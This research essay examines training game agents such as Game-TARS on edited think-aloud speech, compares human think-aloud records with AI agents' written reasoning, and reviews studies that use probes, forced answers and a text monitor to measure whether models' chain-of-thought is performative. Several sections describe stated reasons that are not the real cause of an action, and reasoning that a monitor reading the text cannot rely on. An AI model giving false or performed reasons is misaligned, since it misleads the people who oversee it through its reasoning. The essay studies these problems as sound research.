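Developers who want reasoning to go with recorded play usually have a model add it afterwards. Wang and colleagues object that accurately reconstructing what a player was thinking is "nearly impossible". ByteDance had already run a pilot study that added reasoning to recorded actions while building UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers. The study failed, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives the same explanation. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* similarly says that when players describe their own recordings, their descriptions are not causally tied to what they intended, because the players come up with them in hindsight.

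The psychology supports this, since the students Russo and colleagues tested misreported their thoughts even straight after a task. But speaking during a task doesn't guarantee a think-aloud report, as the commentary drivers showed. Wang and colleagues told players to voice their thoughts at three or more key moments a minute. The player has to judge which moments are key, and Ericsson and Simon put requests for particular kinds of thought at Level 3. Wang and colleagues say a data-collection project for image-understanding models inspired their method. They don't mention any warm-up exercises to teach players not to explain themselves.

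### From the microphone to the training data

Software records the screen, the player's inputs and her voice at the same time. The recording then goes through several rounds of editing.

| Step | What it repairs | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Players speak at three or more key moments a minute | Ordinary recordings of play contain no reasoning | Players may invent a thought to meet the quota |
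| Speech recognition turns the audio into text | The agent learns from text | Words can come out wrong, and the tone that marks a joke disappears |
| A language model removes noise and improves "logical consistency" | Filler, false starts and recognition errors | Doubts and abandoned options may disappear, although they were part of the decision |
| Software matches each action to the right screen frame | Recorded actions lag slightly behind the picture | Very little, unless the matching goes wrong |
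| Software moves each thought to the later action it fits best | People often state a plan well before they act on it | An explanation of one action may become the reason for another |

Matching actions to frames is the easiest step to defend. If an action lags behind the picture, the frame paired with it may already show its effect. An agent trained on such pairs would learn to infer what the player had just done instead of deciding what to do next. Wang and colleagues correct the lag by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen and comparing its path with the recorded mouse movements, so they can check the timing against what happened on screen.

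*Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent for the adventure game Genshin Impact, reports a lag of 0.8 to 2 seconds between the video and the input log before correction. A lag that long could make a short remark seem to come before a key press that it actually followed.

The language model has no such fact to check against when it improves a remark's logic. "Left, torch, no, left" might become "I have a torch, so I'll go left." This is more consistent, but the player may have been thinking that she had no torch.

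There is some evidence that language models misrepresent how people think aloud. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) used recordings of ten students solving chemistry problems, and its subtitle describes the models as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". Those models were imitating students, not cleaning up transcripts, but a model with the same tendencies seems likely to make a hesitant player sound surer than she was.

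In ByteDance's work on UI-TARS-2, software also varied the wording of the cleaned transcripts and "enriched" the reasoning, so the final version may contain steps that nobody said or thought.

Moving the thoughts, which Wang and colleagues call thought timestamp relocation, makes sense when the thought is a plan. If a player says "I need wood" while closing a menu and reaches a tree eight seconds later, the remark belongs with the tree. But if she is explaining something she has already done, the remark doesn't belong with any later action. Wang and colleagues don't say how far a thought can move or how many thoughts they moved.

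### One remark, before and after editing

In an invented example, a player reaches a fork where both tunnels are equally long, and turns left because there is a light that way. She explains the turn a moment later, sounding unsure. Then she reaches another fork and turns left again.

| Stage | Words | Time of the words | Left turn nearest the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | "Uh, left, 'cause it's, I dunno, shorter? Wait, is it?" | 13.5 s | The first, at 12.1 s |
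| Transcription | "left cause it's I don't know shorter wait is it" | 13.5 s | The first, at 12.1 s |
| Clean-up | "The left path is shorter, so I'll go left." | 13.5 s | The first, at 12.1 s |
| Frame matching | No change | 13.5 s | The first, now at 12.0 s |
| Relocation | No change | 17.9 s | The second, at 18.0 s |

The finished example shows a player who thinks the left path is shorter and then goes left. The real player was guessing, immediately doubted her guess, and was talking about a different fork. Yet each edit was reasonable by itself, because transcripts need cleaning and the cleaned sentence fits a left turn.

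This is the same kind of data as the "left is shorter" remarks in the discussion of Thought Cloning, and an agent trained on it would learn the same false reason. The editing also makes the problem harder to find. A researcher who wanted to remove every explanation spoken after the move would need the original timestamps, because in the edited data the words come first.

A plan that a player mutters just before acting on it probably keeps its meaning after editing. Wang and colleagues give no figures showing whether most remarks were more like that or the one above.

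### When to think

Game-TARS can act every 50 to 100 milliseconds. At three thoughts a minute, a player voices one thought every 200 to 400 steps, and on most steps she keeps holding the same key. Wang and colleagues therefore train the agent to write thoughts only at important moments, which they call sparse thinking. Each recording must also have a planning thought at the start and a summary thought at the end.

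They compared sparse thinking with two alternatives, writing nothing and writing a thought at every step:

| | No thoughts | A thought at every step | Sparse thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft tasks completed | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| Reward in Doom, a shooter | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Time to first checkpoint in a racing game (lower is better) | 12.4 s | 11.3 s | 9.3 s |
| Score in 2048, a number puzzle | 445 | 986 | 924 |
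| Average tokens per step | 22 | 68 | 37 |

Thinking more than doubled the score in 2048, where each move affects many later ones. In Doom, the agent did best when it wrote nothing. Sparse thinking worked best in Minecraft and the racing game and was never worst, so it looks like a good compromise. However, Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

They also report that when the agent thought at every step, it could conclude that it had already reached a goal and stop acting too early. This resembles the BabyAI agent that got stuck on a blue box. It suggests that the thoughts affect what Game-TARS does, since text written only for show wouldn't stop an agent from playing. The comparison in the table is weaker evidence of this, because an agent that writes before acting also gets more computation, which might help regardless of what the words mean.

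The thoughts also serve as the agent's memory. When its history gets too long for the model to take in, the software deletes the older screen images and keeps only the thoughts, which lets the agent remember the outline of more than 2,000 steps. But it remembers only what it wrote about the older steps. If it turns left because of a light but writes that the left path is shorter, then a thousand steps later the false reason is the only one it has, and may start to influence where it goes.

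### Choosing thoughts by whether they predict the move

After the main training, Wang and colleagues found that the recorded speech had not worked as well as they had hoped. Much of it was too abstract to guide the next action, and so was the reasoning that models had added to other recordings. Some players had also stopped playing while they talked, which psychologists could have predicted, since talking tends to slow people down. As a result, a lot of the reasoning was paired with no action.

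Wang and colleagues responded with what they call rejection fine-tuning:

1. The agent goes through recorded games and predicts each action without writing anything. The researchers mark the steps where it fails to predict what the player did.
2. At each marked step, the agent writes a candidate thought and then predicts an action from it.
3. The researchers keep the thought if the predicted action matches the player's, and discard it otherwise.
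4. They merge repeated thoughts, and a language model rewrites the rest to be shorter and clearer.

In this stage the player supplies only the action, and the agent writes the thought. The selection resembles the one in *UI-TARS*, and a false reason can pass it in the same way.

Starting with the moves that the agent failed to predict creates another problem. Many of these moves will be real decisions that need some thought, but others will be slips of the thumb or whims. For those, the procedure rewards the agent for finding a sensible-sounding thought that leads to an arbitrary action, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave sensible-sounding reasons for arbitrary choices.

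A thought can also get through by luck. If the agent would go left three times in ten whatever it wrote, ten attempts would produce at least one match about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts they allowed, or whether they checked that a thought still leads to the right action after the language model has rewritten it.

The procedure should still make thoughts more useful on average, because a thought that says nothing about the next move will usually fail.

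### How much of the data was human speech

Wang and colleagues list the main training data by source:

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| People thinking aloud as they played, across 500 games | 127 billion |
| Play with reasoning that a model added afterwards, across 50 games | 45 billion |
| Play without any reasoning, across 50 games | 61 billion |
| Agents doing research, programming and other computer work | over 20 billion |
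| General images, video and text | 200 billion |

These add up to about 453 billion tokens, although Wang and colleagues give the total as 526 billion. With either total, the think-aloud recordings make up roughly a quarter of the data. They are 74% of the game data that includes reasoning, and the other 26% contains the after-the-fact reasoning that Wang and colleagues criticise. The counts seem to cover whole recordings, including screen images and key presses, so the players' words must be a much smaller share.

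Game-TARS played well for its time. One version, with 2.5 billion active parameters, completed 72% of Minecraft tasks that involved exploring and handling objects, 55% of those that used menus and 66% of those that involved combat. The best earlier agents in the comparison completed 42%, 37% and 32%. Game-TARS also scored higher than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four Doom maps tested.

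Game-TARS beat people who were new to the games at two of the four browser games it was tested on, none of which it had trained on. Wang and colleagues compared its best result from five or more runs with the best result from at least four people, and paused the games while the agent chose its next move.

These results don't show how much the human speech helped. Wang and colleagues did not train a version without it, or one in which a model's reasoning replaced it. They report that data from other games raised the Minecraft success rate from 42% to 65%, and that general data and recordings of other agents raised it to 72%. But the data from other games added actions as well as speech. They also tried training in stages, with the human recordings in a stage of their own, and might have measured the effect there. They report only that training in stages hurt the final result, which is why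 they mixed all the data together.

*Lumine* gives some reason to doubt that the words have to come from the person who was playing. Experienced players watched 15 hours of recorded play and wrote about 15,000 thoughts in the first person, as if the player were thinking in real time. They were told to place each thought before the action it went with. The trained agent could complete missions lasting hours, but it had already learned to play from 1,731 hours of recordings without such thoughts, so the thoughts may explain only part of its success. Still, the result suggests that reasoning can help an agent even if the player never had those thoughts.

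### Reasons the agent gives

Some of Game-TARS's thoughts sound like a tutorial. In Temple Run, a game about running along a track full of obstacles, it describes a stone wall that "you had to crouch down to pass through". This wording may come from players explaining the game to a listener. But the agent's Minecraft prompt specifies thoughts in Chinese, so the "you" and the past tense could also come from translation.

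The printed thoughts don't always match the actions beside them. At the start of a flying game, the agent writes that it must quickly change direction to avoid obstacles, but then presses nothing. In the racing game, it writes that a car has passed and it should return to the middle lane, but it only accelerates. Wang and colleagues omit many steps from these samples, and a thought can guide several seconds of play, so the agent may have steered soon afterwards.

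Wang and colleagues did not run an editing test or a hidden-cue test. Both would have been fairly easy, because they were already running the browser games in software that could pause them. For an editing test, they could have changed "jump" to "slide" in a thought about an obstacle and seen which key the agent pressed.

According to the agent's instructions for Temple Run, a red arrow will appear on the screen at the beginning to show which key to press. The agent's first thought is that an obstacle has appeared and it needs to jump, and it presses the up key. It never mentions the arrow in its printed thoughts. It may well have responded to the obstacle, but it could also have followed the arrow and written about the obstacle because that is what a player would talk about.

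A tester could check whether the agent's stated reason is the real one by making the arrow point down while leaving the obstacle in place. If the agent then slid into the obstacle and still gave the obstacle as its reason, the stated reason would be false. Good scores aren't enough to tell, because an agent that follows the arrow and one that watches for obstacles would both do well as long as the arrow is right.

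### Later work with recorded speech

No game agent published in 2026 seems to have trained on recorded speech at this scale. *NitroGen* (2026) uses behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, in which the players display their button presses on the screen. It learns from the button presses, not from what the players say. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded players thinking aloud, but to study how people learn.

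The closest successor, *BC Protocol* (2026), comes from outside games and describes a way to turn recorded conversations between two experts into chain-of-thought text for training language models. Under its editing rule, which is almost the opposite of ByteDance's, editors should remove small talk but keep the hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction, on the grounds that a model learns more from these than from the correct conclusion alone. Editors following this rule would probably keep the "Wait, is it?" from the player at the fork.

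But the editors also discard fragments with gaps in their logic, which could remove a good deal of real thinking. And they cut the follow-up questions. An expert asked "Why did you rule that out?" may come up with a reason on the spot because a colleague wants one. Once the question is gone, the answer reads as an unprompted thought.

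## Human think-aloud records compared with the written reasoning of AI agents

ByteDance cleaned up its players' speech because it wanted a capable agent. Researchers who study human thinking prefer to keep the hesitations and mistakes, so their recordings better show what people say when they have no viewers to please. Some have also compared the recordings with the written reasoning of AI systems doing the same tasks.

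### Turning speech into a map of moves

In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while trying ten of these problems each, and had 60 others play without being asked to speak. The researchers believe this was the largest think-aloud experiment ever.

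Software transcribed the speech, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers a player has left, and each line joining two points is an operation. In the invented example below, a player starts with 3, 5, 6 and 9.

| What the player says | What the graph records |
|---|---|
| "nine and six, fifteen" | A line from 3, 5, 6, 9 to 3, 5, 15 |
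| "no" | Nothing |
| "six fives, thirty" | A line from 3, 5, 6, 9 to 3, 9, 30 |
| "take nine, twenty-one" | A line from 3, 9, 30 to 3, 21 |
| "and three" | A line from 3, 21 to 24 |

If a player works backwards by asking whether she can make 12 and 2, the graph shows a line from 24 back to that pair. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that a thought like "There has to be some multiplication here" has no place in the graph because it names no numbers. Two of the researchers also made graphs of 50 transcripts by hand, and agreed with each other somewhat more than with Claude. At their pace the whole dataset would have taken 816 hours, while Claude finished it in less than two hours for $74.

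The graphs show people mostly trying one operation after another. They worked backwards in only 9% of trials, although those who set one such subgoal solved 65% of problems, while those who set none solved 53%. People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest. Of those who failed the division problems, 47% never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that many people failed because division didn't occur to them. That is probably right, but the graphs contain only what people said, and some may have thought of dividing and dismissed it without saying so.

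Players often went silent, even though software prompted them to speak when they did. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant. Some of these transcripts read "Thank you", which the transcription software tends to produce when it receives silence. If a developer didn't notice this error, an agent trained on the transcripts could learn to say "Thank you" when it has nothing to say.

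Even with these gaps, speech can reveal things about a decision that the choice doesn't. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) describes an automated search for models of how people make decisions. When the search used people's speech as well as their choices, it found models that predicted better and had a different structure.

### Games without instructions

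The think-aloud dataset in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, from October 2026, covers longer problems from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on coloured grids. The games come with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The dataset has 144 successful runs by 64 people across 25 games, with 136,876 actions in total, or about 950 per run.

The researchers compared these with 250 published runs by AI agents. In 100 of them a language model played directly, and in the other 150 it had a harness, which is software that helps the model with things like memory and planning. The AI figures below come from successful runs with the VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World harnesses.

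| | People (144 runs) | AI agents (119 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| False beliefs about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Corrections of those beliefs | 11 | 451 |
| Failed attempts to reach a goal | 1,002 | 822 |

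A qualitative description says how something works but leaves out some of the conditions, timing or amounts. One human player said an enemy was following their path and that they planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't say how far behind them it moved. In the same game, an AI agent recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row coordinates and a cycle of eight moves.

People also seem more willing than agents to try things just to see what happens. One player saw some purple objects, said they didn't know what they were, and clicked on them. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the annotators put 35.5% of the agents' information-seeking actions in a mixed category, compared with 0.1% of people's. If most of those mixed actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the gap would almost disappear.

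People and agents each corrected about three quarters of their false beliefs, but the annotators found about five false beliefs in every AI run and only about one in every ten human runs. Yet people and agents both made about seven failed attempts per run, so it is hard to believe that people misunderstood the games so much less often.

A better explanation is that people rarely state a false belief clearly enough for it to be counted. Tentative guesses didn't count as beliefs, and vague statements are hard to prove wrong. "It follows me" is true whether the enemy is two steps behind or three, but an agent that writes "three steps" is wrong if it is two. The researchers suggest that the agents' errors may be easier to see because the agents' notes and code make explicit claims.

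### Insights that never became sentences

Players sometimes explained a new insight in detail. At other times they only exclaimed, and the annotators had to infer the insight from what the player did next. If a player clicks around aimlessly for a minute, says "Oh!", and heads straight for the exit, the exclamation shows when something changed, but only the later moves suggest what it was.

Ordinary transcript clean-up would probably delete the "Oh!" as noise. A language model asked to write out the missing insight could only guess, as GPT-5 did for the computer tutorials.

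The players completed 1,057 levels, but the annotators found evidence in only 228 of them that the player had recognised every main rule introduced by then. Players may never have recognised some of the rules, since people can finish a level without understanding everything in it. They probably did recognise others but kept playing without saying so.

Even when people think aloud, they may also report a thought late. One player mentioned having taken an object for a teleport pipe, like those in the Mario games, only after trying to use it, and then rejected the idea. On average, the first evidence that people recognised a rule came about 91 actions after they first triggered it, compared with 24 for agents with harnesses. People may have understood more slowly, or they may have understood without saying so.

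AI records have gaps too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games when it played directly and all 25 with a harness that preserved more of its reasoning. But its public records from the harness runs contain less evidence of what it understood. They show it recognising only 41.2% of the rules it met, compared with 77.5% when it played directly.

### Problems with the comparison

The researchers were an audience of sorts for the ARC-AGI-3 players, though nobody was watching for entertainment. They paid the players and told them that a detailed "think-aloud explanation" mattered more than speed. If a player was silent for about ten seconds, a reminder to speak appeared. Asking for an explanation goes against Ericsson and Simon's standards. It also makes the unvoiced insights more striking, since the players were strongly encouraged to talk.

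The human data include only completed games. If all 64 people had the usual three games, they could have produced 192 runs, so at least a quarter are missing. People who gave up may have held more false beliefs and corrected fewer of them. Excluding failed runs matters much less for the three AI harnesses, which failed in six of 125.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the annotation. The researchers checked 100 of the judgements about when a player recognised a rule and found 97 correct. All 30 of the judgements they checked about the purpose of an action were correct, though that result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. They report no such check for the qualitative descriptions or the false beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol also played in some of the AI runs, and it may interpret its own notes more easily than a person's mumbled speech.

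The most serious problem is that developers built these AI systems to write things down. Schema builds a working model of each game in code, and OPINE-World writes programs and tests them against recorded play. Programs need exact numbers, so vague descriptions are of little use. The 14.3% may therefore reflect the harness more than the language model inside it. The researchers call their comparisons descriptive, which seems right, because the comparisons show only that the two kinds of record differ, not that people and models think differently.

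### Fragments and finished explanations

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* avoids part of this problem because its researchers asked a model to produce the same kind of speech as people. They gave GPT-4.1 a remark a student had made while solving a chemistry problem and asked it to write the student's next one. They did this for 630 remarks, sometimes adding the problem and the tutoring software's feedback.

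GPT-4.1's remarks were generally much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. The extra information made them follow more closely still. In one case, a student had said only "Two atoms". GPT-4.1 continued with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and then worked through the whole problem.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of steps right, but it gave them an average 69% chance of success, which rose to 83% when it had more information. The researchers suspect it learned mostly from experts' solutions, which leave out confusion and frustration. The sample was small, and the prompt didn't describe how beginners talk, so a better prompt might have helped. A smaller model showed the same tendencies.

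People can also learn to sound like finished text. In the household recordings by Liu and colleagues, volunteers announced their movements in sentences such as "I use my right hand to grasp the handle and pull the door open." Few people think in such sentences when they open a door. The volunteers reason explicitly mainly when they state a plan at the start of a task and when an obstacle forces a change. The rest is mostly a list of movements. The software splits the recording into clips at silences of more than two seconds, so a volunteer's hesitation appears only as a break between clips.

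Fragmented speech can help a listener notice that the speaker is getting a problem wrong. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 records of people thinking aloud with 192,000 pieces of reasoning by 18 models. When people were getting a problem wrong, their speech became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when it was wrong.

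Training an AI agent on hesitant human speech could teach it to hesitate where people usually get lost, which may not be where the agent itself is lost. Its hesitation might then be an unreliable signal for a supervisor who wants to know when it is in trouble.

### Training on human solutions and on models' solutions

A more practical objection to human reasoning as training data is that models often learn less from it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three kinds of worked solution: solutions written by people, a larger model's solutions with right answers, and the same larger model's solutions with wrong answers. For some tests, they also had the larger model reword the human solutions without changing the logic.

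The table gives each model's best accuracy after training on each kind of solution. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model and test | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers | Human-written, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, competition mathematics | 17% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| Gemma 9B, competition mathematics | 30% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
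| Gemma 2B, school mathematics | 29% | 40% | 38% | Not reported |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 39% | 59% | 58% | Not reported |
| Qwen 1.5B, programming | 28% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

In every row of the table, training on a model's wrong solutions gave better results than training on people's correct ones. The pattern didn't hold for the Qwen model on competition mathematics, where it was already good before training and did about as well with the human solutions as with any others.

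Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a wrong answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. They examined ten wrong solutions by one model and found only minor problems in six. They also examined ten solutions with the right answer and found faulty reasoning in four. In one of these, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one in mathematics. It counted the same three combinations three times, missed the other six, and got the correct answer of nine.

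The other explanation is that model-written solutions are closer to what the model in training would have written itself. Before training, Gemma 2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct model-written ones. This loss is the same kind of penalty as in Thought Cloning, but with natural logarithms. These values mean that the model typically gave the next piece of a word about a 42% chance in human text and a 57% chance in model-written text. When the model already predicts the wording well, it presumably has less to learn about style and can learn more from the steps.

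*Quiet-STaR* (2024) already described human-written reasoning as "off-policy" for a language model, meaning the model would probably not have produced it.

The rewording experiment supports this account, because accuracy rose although the logic stayed the same. But rewording made the text only slightly more predictable to the model. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, rewording also added a final line to the human solution, giving the answer in the format the test requires. Lines like this may account for some of the gain.

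Closeness alone is also not enough. When the researchers had the larger model write complete nonsense as solutions, these were about as predictable to Gemma 2B as good ones, but its accuracy fell to 8% after training on them. On Countdown, a generalised version of the Game of 24, models scored 34% to 38% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones.

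These human solutions were written for readers, so they are unlike muttering to oneself. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing human thought by asking former mathematics competitors to write down their thinking in great detail for 50 problems. A model trained on the results solved 5.5% of a set of hard problems, compared with 19.3% when the same model was trained on 50 solutions by a reasoning model.

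Du and colleagues then revised the human solutions, first adding headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of these changes helped, and the last version scored 4.5%. Having a language model edit that version raised the score to between 7.8% and 10.0%. Deleting phrases like "but wait" from the reasoning model's solutions made almost no difference.

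Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions worked less well because several people wrote them in different styles. They also observe that people usually write a solution after solving the problem, and so reconstruct their reasoning instead of recording it. Thinking aloud would avoid much of this reconstruction, but the style would probably be even less familiar to a model, since few solutions in its training data read like "carry the 2, fourteen, let's see".

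If closeness matters as much as these results suggest, developers who want good scores have a reason to make human speech more like what a model would write. This may be part of why ByteDance had language models clean up its players' remarks and later trained the agent on thoughts the agent had written itself. Each of these steps makes the data easier to learn from but less like a record of a person. Neither step selects for true reasons, because a model can easily predict a sentence like "the left path is shorter" whether or not it gives the true reason.

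The effect may weaken with scale. Chandra and colleagues trained models of at most nine billion parameters on at most several thousand solutions, and Du and colleagues used only 50. A model trained on enough human speech would start to predict it well, but nobody seems to have measured how much speech that would take.

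## Testing whether a model's reasoning is performed

Models can write fluent reasoning whether or not they need it, so reading the text is not enough to tell whether the reasoning is performed. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may write that it should go through the options carefully, even though it could have answered immediately. A model that had to work out the answer might write the same sentence. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to find out what the model would answer at each point in its reasoning and compare that with what the text has revealed so far.

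In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

### Probes, forced answers and a monitor

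A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on unfinished pieces of reasoning to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. The probe combines activations from all the text so far. Its predictions matched R1's final choice 88% of the time, averaged over every point in R1's MMLU reasoning.

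A powerful classifier might work out the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. To check this, the researchers trained an identical probe on random answers, and it scored 28%, no better than chance. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time scored only 32%.

The researchers also forced the model to answer early. They cut off its reasoning partway, inserted text that ended the thinking and began the answer, and recorded which letter the model gave the highest probability. Lanham and colleagues had used this kind of test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to check whether models rely on what they write. The test needs no classifier, but a model may handle the sudden interruption badly.

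Finally, a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same unfinished text. It had to name the option the model seemed to be heading for, or report that it couldn't tell. It was instructed not to solve the question itself or count neutral discussion of an option as support for it.

In an invented example, the three methods might give these results:

| Text so far | Probe | Forced answer | Monitor |
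|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Canberra, 92% | Canberra | Can't tell |
| "I need to recall Australia's capital." | Canberra, 93% | Canberra | Can't tell |
| "Sydney is the largest city, but that doesn't make it the capital." | Canberra, 93% | Canberra | Can't tell |
| "So it must be Canberra." | Canberra, 97% | Canberra | Canberra |

The probe and the forced answer both point to Canberra before the model has written anything, so the text looks performative.

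The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. A monitor that could use its own knowledge of Australia would probably guess Canberra much sooner. So a wide gap shows that the text reveals the answer late, but not that the model is hiding it.

### Turning the gap into a rate

Boppana and colleagues calculated how often each method identified the model's eventual answer at each point in the reasoning, then fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracies. The performativity rate is the average difference between the slope of the curve for the probe (or the forced answers) and the slope of the curve for the monitor.

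Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the full reasoning, while the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. If the full length counts as 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, and the rate is the difference, 0.45. The text greatly improves the monitor's accuracy but adds little to what the probe could already detect. If both accuracies rise from 30% to 90%, the rate is zero.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
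|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares the slopes of the probe and the monitor, so a rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was performative. The rate also misses a constant lead. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, though, all the methods started near chance and improved together, which looks like a model working out its answer as it writes.

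The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS. R1's rate was about 35 times as high on MMLU as on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS's was not quite twice as high. The researchers had trained the probes on MMLU, and the GPT-OSS probe was only 51% accurate on GPQA-Diamond. But the forced answers don't depend on a probe, and they show about the same contrast. So GPT-OSS's reasoning seems to have been partly performative even on the hard questions.

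### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "I see now". If they did this only for show, they would presumably do it just as often when they were already sure. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label each place where a model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something. They then picked out R1's most confident MMLU responses, the 215 of 522 in which the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

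R1's responses in which the probe never fell below 90% contained 20 such turns per 1,000 steps, while its other responses contained 45. For GPT-OSS the figures were 53 and 96. The turns therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty to some extent. But the abstract's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot is too strong, because the published rates imply that roughly one in seven of R1's turns came from the first group.

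The results are also inconsistent at the level of single steps. The researchers looked for places where the model reconsidered within ten steps of a large change in the probe's reading. On MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a change as at other times, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. GPT-OSS seemed to reconsider before the changes, so the writing may have caused them. These patterns varied considerably with the window and the threshold for a large change, so "wait" is not a reliable sign that the model is changing its mind at that moment.

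### Stopping the model early

If a model has settled on its answer, it should do about as well without the rest of its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at different thresholds.

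R1 could skip half its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond even though its rate there was only 0.012, because the rate measures the gap between the probe and a monitor that reads the text. Once R1 has written down its answer, the monitor can identify it too, so any rechecking after that adds nothing to the gap, even if it is unnecessary.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured this leftover text directly. They made the models answer after every sentence of reasoning and kept only the responses in which reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often then rechecked their work, but this hardly changed their answers.

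To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard competition problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore affected the answers much less than the earlier text, but it still had an effect.

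Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. Much of this difference probably arises because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the questions it least needs to reason about.

### Models that copied their reasoning

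DeepSeek also made smaller reasoning models by training existing Qwen models on solutions that R1 had written. This process, called distillation, is imitation learning with R1 as the demonstrator. If copying another model's reasoning taught a model only to produce text that looks like reasoning, these models should be good examples of that.

On MMLU, the probe could often identify the full R1's answer from the start of its reasoning. For the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This model was trained on R1's text, presumably including some that R1 wrote after reaching an answer. But it had less knowledge than R1, so it seems to have needed to write out its reasoning to reach its answers. Reasoning learned by imitation can therefore still help a model reach an answer when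 the task is hard for it.

A probe can also miss an answer that is there. Most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model didn't work, possibly because their training was unstable. For the smallest model, however, forced answers were even less accurate than the probe. This is consistent with the model not having settled on an answer, though the interruption itself may also have lowered its accuracy.

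Sullivan and Koller (2026) found something similar in other small models. Their paper, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, is mainly about how reinforcement learning can push a model's reasoning away from ordinary language, but they also tested whether the reasoning was performative. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating worked solutions. They then gave each model increasing portions of its own reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to its eventual answer.

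In nearly all the models, this probability rose as the portion grew, which suggests that the models were using what they wrote. The exceptions were Gemma models trained by imitation, which the researchers had picked for their low accuracy to match the reinforcement-learning versions. In another test, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from a different question. The probability of the original answer fell by 0.84 to 0.92 in the Qwen models, but by only 0.05 in one of the weak Gemma models.

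These results don't really conflict with those for R1. R1 can answer many MMLU questions from memory, while a small model usually has to work through a sum. The small models could also have reached the answer early on a minority of questions without this showing in an average over all of them.

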